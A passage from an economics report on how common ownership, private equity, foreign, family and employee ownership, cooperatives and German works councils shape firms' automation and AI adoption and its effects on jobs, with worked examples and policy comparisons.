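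The models disagree because each leaves out the effect that drives the other's result. In one version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, wages can fall, but companies take the wage as given and ignore their own effect on it. In the model of Emmens and colleagues, companies take the price of their products as given, so layoffs never lose any company a customer. An owner of several companies would care about both effects. When one company automates a task, the others pay lower wages because there is less competition for workers, but they also lose sales because workers have less to spend. Shared owners speed up automation if the saving on wages is larger than the loss from lower sales.

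The two effects can be compared in the seven-company example. Suppose the seven are the only employers in their area and sell to the same customers, and workers still earn $1 per task and spend half of it on the industry's products. The result then depends on how far local wages drop when there are fewer jobs:

| Fall in local wages when employment falls by 1 per cent | Wages that rivals save per automated task | Sales that rivals lose | Effect of shared owners |
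|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 17 cents | 39 cents | Less automation |
| 0.7 per cent | 60 cents | 60 cents | None |
| 1 per cent | 86 cents | 73 cents | More automation |

In the top row, the lost job lowers the remaining workers' pay by 20 cents in total. Rivals employ six-sevenths of those workers, so they save 17 cents. But displaced workers spend 35 cents less and the remaining workers 10 cents less, and rivals bear six-sevenths of that drop in spending too. The town with two employers also had a wage response of 0.2 per cent, so if its companies had sold everything to local workers, the lost sales would probably have outweighed the savings on wages.

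Few companies sell only to people they could hire, so a shared owner's interest in automation depends on whether its companies share workers or customers. Two factories in one town that sell across the whole country lose almost no customers when they lay off local workers, so a shared owner gains from lower wages and prefers machines. A shared owner would want fewer layoffs at two retail chains that serve the same customers but hire in different regions. The patent results suggest that the wage effect was stronger among American companies with patents, many of which probably sell well beyond the areas where they hire. There is no similar test for local services such as restaurants, clinics or repair shops, where workers and customers are more often the same people.

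The effect of shared ownership also depends on how easily workers can find other jobs at similar pay. If they can do so easily, one company's hiring has little effect on wages and its layoffs have little effect on spending, so shared owners make little difference either way. Many office workers can take jobs outside their own area, which should weaken the wage motive for companies that replace office work with AI.

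The breadth of a fund's portfolio matters too, because a displaced worker spends less on everything, and a fund with shares in every industry bears more of that loss than a fund that owns only competitors. *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure* (Azar and Vives, 2021) models an economy in which companies can influence both prices and wages. With a single industry, more common ownership lowers employment and real wages. With several industries, a fund that owns companies in all of them has a reason to let each one expand, because growth in one industry raises demand in the others. The airline study supports this part of the theory, since fares rose with common ownership inside the industry and fell with common ownership across industries. Even with lower prices, wages and employers' power over them could become problems if common ownership across industries keeps growing, according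 to an IESE Insight interview about this research.

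## Do private equity, foreign, family and employee owners automate differently?

An index fund owns a few per cent of thousands of companies. A private equity firm usually owns most or all of each company it buys, so it can replace the managers and change the strategy within months. About 12 million people, or 8 per cent of the US labour force, work for companies owned by private equity, according to Iyengar's *The Employee Ownership Mirage*. Foreign parents, families and worker cooperatives can have just as much control, but they differ in how long they expect to remain owners and in what they lose when a worker is displaced.

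### Private equity and routine jobs

A private equity firm typically gives managers a financial stake in the company and sells it after about six years. In theory, private equity ownership could speed up automation or slow it down. An owner who wants a high resale price has good reason to push through changes that earlier managers put off to avoid conflict with their staff. But payments on the debt from the purchase use money that could have bought machines, and the debt raises the risk of bankruptcy.

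Olsson and Tåg (2012), in *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization*, looked for the first effect in Sweden, where official registers record every worker's jobs over time. They studied 409 buyouts between 2002 and 2008 and the more than 42,000 people who worked at those companies just before the sale. They matched the companies with similar ones that had no buyout, and compared the workers' unemployment over the four years before and after the buyouts.

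On average, buyouts made no difference to unemployment. But in companies less productive than their peers, the share of routine workers who became unemployed rose by 10.2 percentage points, nearly doubling from about 11 per cent. For workers whose jobs could move abroad, the rise was 8.6 points. The two groups overlap only a little. Most of those who lost their jobs found new ones within a year.

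Olsson and Tåg attribute the losses to automation and offshoring that earlier managers had delayed. They have no records of machines, so their evidence is indirect. The less productive companies increased their intangible assets after the buyout, and their productivity rose. But intangible assets include licences and brands as well as software, so the increase may not reflect automation. Companies can also cut routine jobs by outsourcing them. In a 2009 survey, about 27 per cent of union chairs at Swedish companies with private equity owners reported outsourcing.

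### Workers who gained from buyouts

Agrawal and Tambe (2016), in *Private equity and workers' career paths*, used résumés from a large US job site to compare people whose employer went through a buyout with similar people at similar companies. After a buyout, spells of employment were 6 to 9 percentage points longer on an annualised basis. The gains were largest in jobs that information technology had changed, such as analysing data or solving problems with a computer, and people in these jobs also earned more in the long run. Agrawal and Tambe think that the new owners invested in technology and that workers learned skills they could take to other employers. For example, a machinist might learn to program a computer-controlled lathe.

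People who left the same companies before the buyout had careers much like those of their matches, which counts against the possibility that the buyers simply picked companies with better staff. The data cover only people who posted a résumé, so they probably miss some who stopped looking for work.

Both results can be true, because new technology can remove routine tasks and raise the value of other work in the same company. The effect on jobs also depends on the kind of deal. *From Wall Street to Work Floor* (Olsson and Tåg, 2023) reviews research on thousands of US buyouts. Employment grew by 13 per cent when the company was already privately held and fell by 13 per cent when it was listed on the stock market. Plants that the company owned at the time of the buyout lost about 6 per cent of their jobs over five years, but new plants made up for most of this loss. The people who lost jobs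 at the old plants did not necessarily get jobs at the new ones.

### The 2026 agreements with AI developers

Private equity firms were investing in digital technology before generative AI became common. Srinivasan and Baik (2024), in *Private Equity and Digital Transformation*, found that companies spent more on information technology and advertised more jobs requiring AI skills after a private equity investment. This is an association, and it was stronger where the investor already knew the technology well.

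In 2026 private equity firms also began to invest in AI suppliers. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman launched Ode, which Mergers & Acquisitions' *Anthropic, Blackstone and H&F Launch Ode, AI Services Company* (2026) describes as a team of engineers and operators who install Anthropic's models in large businesses. Dina's *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (2026) describes it as a $1.5 billion venture. Bain is among the private equity backers of a rival, the OpenAI Deployment Company, according to Canton's *Bain's Max de Groen* (2026). The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (PESP), which campaigns against the industry's practices, puts that deal at $4 billion. PESP's *AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's partners have access to more than 2,000 portfolio companies and clients. It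 also lists 71 large employers owned by the firms in these deals, with almost 2 million workers in total.

An owner with a stake in an AI supplier may want more automation than the company itself does. Suppose a private equity firm owns a company and 30 per cent of its AI supplier. A worker costs the company 30 an hour, and an AI system that does the same work costs 31. A company that considers only its own costs keeps the worker. But if the supplier makes a profit of 5 on the sale, the firm's share is 1.50, which leaves it 0.50 better off after the extra cost of 1. The strength of this incentive depends on the terms of the deals and on whether the outside investors whose money bought the company accept the extra cost.

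How the ventures charge could also affect whether they automate work or help staff do more of it. They are still working out their prices, and Ode wants clients to pay for results, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Payment for lowering the wage bill would give the engineers reason to look for tasks to automate, while payment for raising sales would equally reward a tool that helps staff serve more customers.

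Private equity firms have begun to place AI experts inside the companies they own, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). Earlier data suggest that placing people in companies is an effective way to spread a strategy. Pak's *Owning With Style* (2026) followed nearly 9 million employees at 12,775 US companies that received their first private equity investment. Afterwards, these companies increased their hiring from the owner's other companies more than did companies where the same owner had announced a deal and then cancelled it. Most of these hires were managers or worked in finance and operations. The companies that made such hires also came to resemble the rest of the owner's portfolio in the kinds of work they did. Pak's study is not about AI, but if one owner's early experiments with AI replace workers, hires like these could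 carry that approach to dozens of other companies.

The evidence on jobs so far consists of individual cases. PESP's *Private equity’s AI strategy* (2026) describes the German publisher Axel Springer, in which the private equity firm KKR invested. In 2023 the publisher told staff that it would part with people whose tasks AI or other automated processes now did. PESP notes that its workforce fell from 17,000 in 2021 to 10,000, but the company split in two in 2025, and many of those people may work for the other half. PESP's second case is the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which went from about 15,000 workers to 13,000 after a 2022 buyout. The buyers had borrowed roughly $10 billion, so they had reason to cut costs with or without AI. PESP chose both cases because they worried it, and it doesn't compare either company with similar ones under other owners.

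### Activist hedge funds

Activist funds usually buy only a minority stake, often just over 5 per cent. Brav, Jiang and Kim (2015), in *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, matched 368 campaigns at US companies between 1994 and 2007 to Census records on individual factories. Productivity at the factories had been falling before the fund stepped in, but it more than recovered within three years. Hours and wages stagnated, although each worker produced more.

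The funds might have bought shares in companies that were about to improve anyway, so Brav and colleagues looked at 199 cases in which a fund already held shares as a passive investor and then declared that it wanted to influence the company. Performance improved after the switch, which suggests that the campaign itself mattered.

This does not look much like so-so automation, in which machines replace people but barely save money. In that case, hours would have fallen and total factor productivity, which counts machines as well as labour, would hardly have moved. The gains seem to have come partly from closer supervision and partly from selling factories to owners who ran them better. In an early version of the study, Brav and colleagues found that output per worker rose significantly only in highly unionised industries, and concluded that most of the gain went to shareholders. Falato and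 colleagues found larger job losses under activist funds, but they covered all industries and did not measure machines.

Private equity firms and activist funds usually plan to sell their stakes within a few years. Pak argues in *Ownership, Corporate Ambidexterity, and AI Adoption* that such owners may favour AI that monitors and optimises existing work, while long-term owners may favour AI that helps a company develop something new. The abstract gives no results. This distinction also does not quite match the one between automation and augmentation, since a system that monitors workers may not replace any of them, and a new product may need few people to make it.

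### Foreign owners

A long-running survey of Spanish manufacturers covers both ownership and robots. Leone (2024), in *Multinationals, Robots, and the Labor Share*, used it to study 102 Spanish companies that foreign companies bought after 1991. The buyers chose companies that were already larger, more productive and more innovative, so Leone compared each acquired company with up to five domestic companies that had similar sales, growth, investment and exports in the year before the takeover.

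After the takeover, the chance that a company used robots rose by about 10 percentage points more than in the matched companies. Labour's share fell by about 4 points. Both estimates were larger without the matching, so part of the unadjusted gap between foreign-owned and domestic companies comes from which companies the buyers chose. The matching cannot remove differences that the survey doesn't record, such as a promising product that only the buyer had noticed.

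Labour's share fell even though employment rose by 11 per cent and wages per worker hardly changed, because spending on materials, energy and outside services rose by 26 per cent. Leone measures labour's share as total wages divided by the sum of total wages and these purchases. If total wages start at 57 and purchases at 43, they rise to about 63 and 54, and labour's share falls from 57 to 54 per cent. Labour's share of value added, the measure used for the national figures, also fell.

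Leone estimates that adopting robots lowers labour's share by about 2 points, and presents this as half of the 4-point fall after a foreign takeover. That overstates the role of robots, because takeovers led only about one company in ten to adopt them. A 2-point effect in those companies lowers the average by just 0.2 points. Unless robots have a much larger effect under foreign owners, most of the fall has other causes.

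The takeovers led to more robots mainly because the new parent gave the company access to export markets, and the company needed to produce more to serve them. Leone found no sign that cheaper finance or technology from the parent was the reason. The companies also became more likely to use computer-aided design and less likely to use older kinds of programmable machine. The survey may miss the worst outcome for workers, because factories that the parent closes drop out of it.

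In *Are foreign private equity buyouts bad for workers?*, Olsson and Tåg found that buyouts in Sweden by domestic private equity firms raised the incidence of unemployment by a fifth and lowered workers' income by 7 per cent, while buyouts by foreign firms did neither. Domestic and foreign firms may have bought different kinds of company, so this is weak evidence that the buyer's nationality itself matters.

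### Families

There is very little direct evidence on whether family companies buy more or fewer robots, and still less on AI. The closest evidence comes from studies of job security. Bassanini, Breda, Caroli and Rebérioux, in *Working in Family Firms* (2013), found that French family companies paid less than others but dismissed fewer people. When they shrank, they relied more than other companies on reducing hiring. A family company that automated in the same way would protect its current staff and hire fewer new people, much like the German plants with works councils. Lower pay would also reduce the saving from each machine.

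Families may also automate less because they cannot or will not raise the money. Olsson and Tåg's 2023 review describes a study of 839 French buyouts in which employment grew 18 per cent more than in similar companies. The growth came from companies that were privately owned before the buyout, usually by a family, and the researchers concluded that the new owners had given them access to credit. The same shortage of credit could also have kept these companies from buying machines that would have created jobs. But the study measured employment, not equipment, and families that sell may differ from those that keep their companies.

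### Employee shareholders

Most employee ownership in the United States takes the form of an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust that holds company shares for the staff as part of their retirement savings. In *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*, Adrianto and Ben-Ner compared manufacturers with ESOPs to conventional ones from 2010 to 2022. They inferred whether a plant used robots or AI by searching job advertisements for terms such as "robot programming" and "machine learning".

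| | Employee-owned plants | Conventional plants | Odds for employee-owned plants, adjusted for size, industry and area | Odds after also adjusting for stock-market listing and use of the other technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1.96% | 0.46% | 2.9 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| AI | 2.35% | 0.54% | 2.6 times as high | 1.4 times as high (not significant) |

Employee-owned plants also started using robots sooner, and plants became slightly more likely to adopt either technology after their company set up an employee ownership plan. Employee ownership therefore does not seem to slow automation and may speed it up.

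Much of the gap could come from how the study detects technology, though. A plant that advertises more jobs has more chances to mention a robot, and employee-owned plants posted about 124 advertisements each, compared with 30 at conventional plants. This fourfold difference is about as large as the unadjusted gap in robots and AI. Adrianto and Ben-Ner adjust for the number of advertisements in a plant's first year in the data, but not for later growth.

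The results on jobs have the same problem. Employee-owned plants increased their job advertisements by about 80 more than conventional plants did after adopting robots, and by about 87 more after adopting AI. This could mean more jobs, or more people leaving whom the plant had to replace. Employment figures exist for only 36 employee-owned plants with robots and 40 with AI. Compared with employee-owned non-adopters, the plants with robots showed no clear change in employment. Those with AI gained about 237 workers each, but the gain is no longer significant in percentage terms. Injury rates at employee-owned and conventional adopters did not differ clearly.

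Plants were more likely to use robots and AI where each employee had more money in the employee ownership plan. Adrianto and Ben-Ner take this as a sign that employees welcome automation when they share in the returns, and argue that the plan's trustee and committee give them a voice. But successful companies have more valuable shares and more money for machines, so the link could arise even if employees had no influence.

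### Why shares without votes may change little

Employees in an ESOP own shares but seldom control the company. The trustee votes the shares, and the board usually appoints the trustee. In unlisted companies, US law gives employees a direct vote only on rare events such as a merger or the sale of the business. In listed companies, employees vote their own shares, but the plans in Adrianto and Ben-Ner's data hold only about 16 per cent of the company on average.

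Take the machine that costs 27 an hour and replaces a worker who earns 30 and could earn 22 elsewhere. Suppose the company has 100 workers who own all of it in equal parts. The machine brings each of them 0.03 an hour, and the displaced worker loses 8. The result depends on who decides and what they know:

| Who decides | What they know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who maximise profit | Anything | They buy the machine |
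| Workers, by vote | Whose job will go | 99 to 1 in favour |
| Workers, by vote | That one job in 100 will go, but not whose | All vote against, because each gains 0.03 and expects to lose 0.08 |

In this example, giving workers shares without votes does not change the decision, because managers buy the machine whoever receives the profit. Profit sharing also barely reduced automation in the model of lost demand. Shares may even speed up automation, because they give the other 99 workers a small reason not to object. Votes make a difference only if workers do not know who will lose their job, or if they care about the colleague who does.

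Some private equity firms now give shares to ordinary employees of the companies they own, a practice Iyengar criticises. If a scheme pays only employees who are still there when the company is sold, those who lose their jobs to automation before then get nothing, and the rest gain from any job cut that raises the sale price.

### Worker cooperatives

In a worker cooperative the members own the company and elect its board, usually with one vote each. Cooperatives tend to adjust pay where other companies adjust jobs. *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992) compared plywood mills in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. When the price of plywood changed, cooperatives mainly changed what members earned, while conventional mills changed how many people they employed. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and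 Schivardi, 2006) found a similar pattern in Italy between 1982 and 1994. Wages in cooperatives were 14 per cent lower on average and varied more, but employment was steadier.

Flexible pay should also prevent some so-so automation, such as the machine that costs 27 an hour, which is not worth buying if the member accepts 26. But an AI system that costs 5 an hour would save the cooperative 25, enough to cover the displaced member's loss of 8 three times over. Members who vote on the purchase can make this payment a condition, while employees who only own shares cannot.

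Cooperatives may also invest too little. Suppose a machine costs each member 1,000 and earns each member 150 a year for ten years. A member who retires in five years gets back only 750 and votes against it, even though it is worth buying. The problem shrinks if members who leave can take the value of their share with them. Hardly any research has tested whether cooperatives buy fewer robots for this reason. Many cooperatives also employ non-members, who have no vote, and machines may take over their work first.

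## What do worker representatives do about AI?

Members of a worker cooperative can vote on an AI system before the company buys it. A German works council cannot vote on the purchase, but the law gives it a say over much of what the company does with the system. A single AI project usually involves some decisions that need the council's consent and others that need only consultation.

### An AI agent in a call centre

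Suppose a call centre has 200 employees and a works council. Management wants an AI agent that answers simple calls about bills, summarises the calls that employees still take, and scores how well they handled them. It expects to need 60 fewer people. The table applies the rights listed in Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, to this case:

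| Step | What the council can do | Can it block the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | Demand documents, comment on the effects and call in an expert at the company's expense | No |
| Letting the AI agent answer customers | Comment | No, if the system records nothing about employees |
| Summarising and scoring employees' calls | Refuse consent | Yes, until a conciliation committee decides |
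| Setting rules for how employees use the AI | Refuse consent | Yes, until the committee decides |
| Using software to rank people for dismissal | Refuse consent to the selection guidelines | Yes, until the committee decides |
| Cutting 60 jobs | Negotiate over whether, when and how | No, it can only delay the cuts |
| Compensating the 60 people | Insist on a plan, which the committee can impose | It can force a plan but not stop the cuts |

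Even the strongest of these rights is not a permanent veto. The conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, can approve the call scoring on conditions, for example that managers see results only for whole teams. Until then the company has to wait, and if it starts anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

The consent right is broad because it covers any system capable of monitoring employees, whether or not managers plan to use it that way. Most workplace AI systems record who used them and when, and Covington tells employers to expect the consent right to matter in every AI project. The right to an expert is also stronger for AI than for other technology. The Works Constitution Act normally lets a council call in an expert only where its work requires one, but this condition counts as met whenever the council has to assess AI. The council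 and the employer still have to agree on the details.

Delay gives the council bargaining power over matters that don't formally require its consent. If the AI agent would save €150,000 a month and the dispute over call scoring takes four months, the delay costs the company €600,000, or €10,000 for each of the 60 jobs. Management might offer better severance or more retraining to get a quick agreement. But it could also drop the scoring and start using the AI agent at once, which would leave the council with much less to bargain with.

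### Assistants need consent more often than replacements

Now suppose the company is choosing between an assistant that listens to each call and suggests answers, so that employees can solve harder problems, and an AI agent that takes the call itself. The company needs the council's consent for the assistant, because the assistant has to process what employees say. The company may only have to consult the council about the AI agent, which can work without any data on employees. The law thus gives the council more power over a tool that could augment employees than over one that replaces them. The consent rule exists to protect privacy, but it could delay the assistant's introduction.

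The compensation plan has the opposite effect, because it makes replacement more expensive. If each of the 60 people received €15,000, the plan would cost €900,000. A company can avoid this cost by not filling jobs when people leave. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, the 60 jobs are gone in 18 months and there is nobody to compensate. It is not known which effect is larger in practice.

### Layoffs in the wrong order

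If the company does dismiss 60 people at once, it must also follow the rules on mass layoffs, which come from EU law. It must consult the workers' representatives, then notify the public employment agency, and only then give notice to the employees. Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, strictly enforced this sequence in two judgments on 1 April 2026. Neither case involved AI, but the same rules apply whatever the reason for the layoffs.

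The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 152/22* (2026) concerned an insolvent airline with about 348 employees. The administrator notified the employment agency of the planned dismissals on 1 July 2020, while consultation with the pilots' representatives was still going on. The consultation ended in an agreement, which the two sides signed on 15 and 20 July, and the administrator dismissed a captain on 29 July. The court held the dismissal invalid because the notification had come before the consultation ended, even though both steps were complete by the time of the dismissal.

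In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 157/22* (2026), the administrator of a small trading company had not notified the agency at all. The court held that this dismissal was invalid too, and that it could not take effect later. The mistake delayed the end of the employee's job by four months, from 31 March to 31 July 2021, when a further dismissal that was not part of the case took effect.

In June 2026, however, the same court decided that slightly overstating the number of layoffs does not automatically invalidate the notification, according to National Law Review's *Minor Errors in German Mass Layoff Notices Do Not Automatically Invalidate Terminations* (2026).

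Consultation does not have to end in agreement, so the call centre's council cannot use these rules to save the 60 jobs. But if the company rushes the consultation, the dismissals could be invalid. If each employee costs €3,500 a month, that could cost the company €210,000 for every month until it has repeated the procedure.

### What Deutsche Telekom agreed

Some companies settle general principles for AI with their council instead of negotiating over each system from scratch. Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* (2022) is an agreement between the telecommunications group and its group works council, signed a month before ChatGPT came out. (KI is the German abbreviation for AI.) Its main rules are:

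- Only people may take personnel decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on an employee, and employees affected by a system's conclusions can demand a review.
- The company may not use AI to analyse employees' emotions or to infer their political views, union membership or sexual orientation.
- Employees must be told when they are dealing with a machine.
- A council can demand an extra check of a running system if there are signs that it is developing badly or that someone is using it in ways the two sides did not agree.

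A joint expert group with four members from each side makes recommendations on AI systems that pose a high risk to employees. Each side has to vote as a block, so neither can win over individual members of the other. Either side can call on the group when they disagree about how risky a system is. The two sides also planned to test five systems already in use to work out how to sort AI by risk and how strictly to regulate each level.

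*KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025), a portrait from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the German unions, calls human control of personnel decisions the central principle. It adds that this rule and the ban on emotion analysis anticipated the EU's AI Act.

The agreement contains no rule on the number of jobs and does not guarantee retraining or pay. A manager can decide to replace a whole team with software and still meet the requirement that a person make the decision. The manifesto therefore protects employees much more from being judged or watched by AI than from losing their work to it.

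### How often councils are involved

Telekom is an unusually well-organised example. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) of the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research centre in Berlin, surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and interviewed 233 of the companies' works councils. The sample leans towards larger companies and industries where AI is useful, and every company had a council.

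Four companies reported a specific agreement on AI in the 2024 survey, and 31 did in 2025. The number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 companies that took part in both years, so the change in the sample does not explain the whole increase. Only about one in eight of the 233 councils had an agreement in 2025, although 62 per cent of the companies used AI in regular operations.

About half of the councils described good cooperation with management, and the other half reported little involvement in planning, introducing or overseeing technology. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack argue that councils with little involvement have to fight repeatedly even for rights the law guarantees. In 2025, 53 per cent of councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35 per cent took part in planning it. Many councils therefore become involved only after managers have chosen a product and decided its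 purpose, when it is too late to argue for technology that assists workers instead of replacing them.

Only 17 per cent of works councils had used their right to an outside expert, hardly more than the year before. One reason may be disagreement over what counts as AI, which 28 per cent of councils reported, up from 22 per cent. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Works Constitution Act mentions AI in three places but does not define it. If a scheduling program counts as AI, the company has to pay for an expert, so managers have a reason to call it ordinary software.

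Consultation may also slow companies down. According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Krzywdzinski accepts that it occasionally does but considers the time well spent.

### Ways around the council

Companies can also arrange their use of AI so that the council has less to decide. Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, studied AI in German personnel departments through a survey of 410 human resources managers, 14 interviews and three group discussions with advisers to councils. They found that vendors stress the word "AI" to attract customers, but that companies or vendors may play it down to avoid the council's scrutiny.

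One vendor of shift-planning software said that it used the label in its marketing. It had also deliberately designed its forecasts of customer or patient numbers to work without personal data, so strict data protection rules and codetermination did not apply to them. This need not be bad for employees, because a system that cannot identify them cannot monitor them individually. The council's right has therefore changed the product without the council doing anything. But employers can still use the software to put fewer people on a shift.

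International companies sometimes transfer personnel functions to affiliates or global service centres, where the German works council has no jurisdiction. A consultant to employee representatives told Kalff and Simbeck that this was becoming more common among companies that wanted to avoid negotiating over sensitive AI analysis. The claim of an increase rests on that consultant's experience alone.

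Some AI use falls outside the works council's right of consent without anyone trying to avoid it. ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, which reports a survey of about 9,800 people, finds that more than 60 per cent of German employees used AI at work in 2024, and that in most cases their employer had not introduced it. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court, a court of first instance, ruled that the council had no right of consent at a company that let staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*. An employer that cannot see into the accounts can hardly use them for monitoring. But employees may still give much of their work to the chatbot, and managers may later notice that they need fewer people.

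### Bargaining without codetermination

Unions elsewhere have to win rules on AI through contracts. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, did so with a strike of almost five months in 2023. The agreement that ended it barred studios from treating AI as a writer or AI-generated text as source material, which might otherwise have reduced writers' credit and pay. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but studios could not require them to and had to tell them when material they were given came from AI. The agreement ran until May 2026.

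Unlike Telekom's manifesto, the writers' agreement also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, in separate clauses. It covered nearly all the large studios, so a studio that kept its writers did not have to fear that its main rivals would undercut it. Compliance is hard to check, though, because an executive who drafts an outline with AI and presents it as their own work leaves little evidence.

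### Do workplaces with representatives use more or less AI?

In the largest German survey, there was no statistically significant difference in generative AI use between establishments with and without a works council, after adjustment for size, age, industry, skills and other features. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) report the results in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, using answers from about 15,000 establishments in the second half of 2025, of which 24 per cent used generative AI. Establishments under an industry-wide wage agreement were slightly less likely to use it. Friedrich and Kagerl suggest that these establishments may be adopting it later, since earlier research found that companies with such agreements invested in software with a delay but not necessarily less in the long run.

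Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) found that in the state of Baden-Württemberg, establishments with a council used AI more often than those without. The two results are compatible if much of the difference comes from establishment size. Large establishments are more likely to have a council, and nationally, 48 per cent of establishments with at least 200 employees used generative AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with fewer than ten.

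*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries across Europe in 2024, when 12 per cent used generative AI for their job. Workers in occupations where AI can do or speed up many tasks were more likely to use it, and the link was stronger where employees had influence over decisions in their organisation. Influence may make people more willing to try new tools, or well-run companies may both listen to staff and encourage AI. The study used employees' own reports of their influence and did not measure whether they had a works council. It found no detectable effect of AI on which tasks people did, though most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024.

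### Do representatives prevent AI job losses?

Two surveys of German companies with councils give very different pictures of job losses:

| | Weizenbaum Institute | WSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Managers and works councils | Works councils in private companies that had introduced AI |
| Fewer jobs because of AI | About a third saw a slight fall | 5.5% expected cuts |
| More jobs because of AI | – | 12.5% expected new jobs |

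WSI is the research institute of the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, whose magazine Böckler Impuls (2026) reports the WSI results for 2025. The WSI survey covered about 3,700 workplaces, but only about a tenth of the private ones had introduced AI, so the 5.5 per cent is at most about 20 councils. The Weizenbaum sample leans towards industries where AI is more useful, and a council may notice a "slight fall" in jobs without regarding it as job cuts. The only finding the surveys share is therefore that large losses were rare.

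Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also asked companies that had become more productive through AI what they did with the gain. Of these, 82 per cent used the time to improve products and correct errors, 70 per cent cut overtime and 40 per cent reduced staff (companies could give several answers). Krzywdzinski and Wotschack stress that only a minority reduced staff, but it is a large minority for a technology that many of these companies had only recently adopted.

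These figures don't show what councils achieved, because neither survey covers companies without one. The WSI researchers suspect that AI affects jobs differently where there is a council, and they leave open whether their results apply elsewhere. The workplaces they studied trained staff extensively, which fits that view, but companies that planned to keep their staff would have trained them anyway.

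### Why results on robots may not apply to AI

The best evidence that councils protect workers comes from German plants that bought their first robots, where councils helped production workers keep their jobs. There are several reasons to doubt that this will hold for AI.

Managers plan and pay for a robot before it is installed on a particular day, so the works council knows when to act and researchers can compare workers before and after. Generative AI often has no such date. Friedrich and Kagerl found that 90 per cent of the establishments using it relied on generally available tools, and only 45 per cent had spent any money on it in the previous financial year.

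AI also keeps changing after a company has introduced it. Suppose the call centre and its council agree in January on a program that summarises calls, and in March the supplier adds a feature that estimates how patient each employee sounds. The council can object, because the feature monitors employees and the council never agreed to it, but only if someone notices it. Either side can normally end such an agreement with three months' notice. Under the Works Constitution Act (Federal Ministry of Justice English text), the agreement's rules on matters like monitoring then stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. Employees stay protected, but the rules may describe a program that no longer exists. According to a model AI agreement from RUB/IGM, a joint office of the Ruhr University Bochum and the union IG Metall, constant updates are hardest for councils in small and medium-sized companies,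 whose members often have to do council work alongside their ordinary jobs.

AI also affects different workers than robots do. In 2025, 59 per cent of information and communication establishments and 50 per cent of those in finance and insurance used generative AI, compared with about 13 to 15 per cent in construction and hospitality. In the robot study, councils made a difference mainly where production workers were easy to replace. If AI makes junior programmers or claims handlers easier to replace, councils might matter more in offices than they did before. They would help much less if companies used AI mainly to avoid hiring, because a council's strongest protections apply when someone stands to lose a job.

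Researchers at Oxford are studying whether works councils affect which kinds of AI a company adopts and how it uses them. Their project, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, combines official company records with new surveys of German employers. It runs from November 2025 to September 2028.

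## Which rules could change AI's effect on jobs?

A works council can delay an AI project and make dismissals more expensive. It cannot change the taxes that make machines cheap, or replace the sales that other companies lose when its employer lays people off. Companies may have several reasons to automate too much, and different rules act on each of them:

| Rule | Reason for over-automation it acts on | Pace | Direction | Who bears the loss |
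|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works-council rights | Worker rents, limits on borrowing | Slightly slower | Unclear | Employers bear more of it |
| Worker directors | Worker rents | Little effect while they are a minority | Little evidence | Possibly fewer layoffs |
| Worker shares | None | No effect, or slightly faster | No effect | Workers share the gains, but those who leave may not |
| Equal taxes on labour and equipment | Tax bias | Slower | Little effect, because helpful equipment also costs more | No direct effect |
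| Tax on each automated task | Lost demand, and rents if the rate is right | Slower | Towards tools that leave tasks with workers | Depends on how the government spends the money |
| Wage insurance | Limits on borrowing, lost demand | No effect, or slightly faster | No effect | Taxpayers bear part of it |
| Competition law | Common ownership | Slower where shared owners hire the same workers, faster where they sell to the same customers | No clear effect | No direct effect |

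Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. It narrows but does not close the gap in the model of lost demand.

The earlier example of four machines helps to compare some of these rules. Each machine replaces a worker who earns 30 an hour and could earn 22 elsewhere, and the machines cost 29, 27, 21 and 15. All figures are per hour:

| Rule | Machines bought | Change in total output | Loss that displaced workers bear | Cost to others |
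|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −4 | 32 | 0 |
| Wage insurance for half of the lost pay | 4 | −4 | 16 | Taxpayers pay 16 |
| Tax of 8 on each automated task | 2 | +8 | 16 | Company pays 16 in tax |
| Employer compensates workers in full | 2 | +8 | 0 | Company pays 16 to workers |

Wage insurance halves the workers' loss but does not stop the two wasteful purchases. The tax and the compensation both stop them, but the tax helps displaced workers only if the government gives them the revenue.

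A tax of 8 is right only if the rent is 8. If the worker could earn 30 elsewhere, the machine that costs 27 would be worth buying, but the tax would prevent the purchase. A government cannot know the rent in every job, while people who negotiate in one workplace have a better idea of what their colleagues would lose. A general tax is better suited to addressing lost demand, which depends on the number of competitors and on how much pay displaced workers recover. A government could estimate both for a whole industry.

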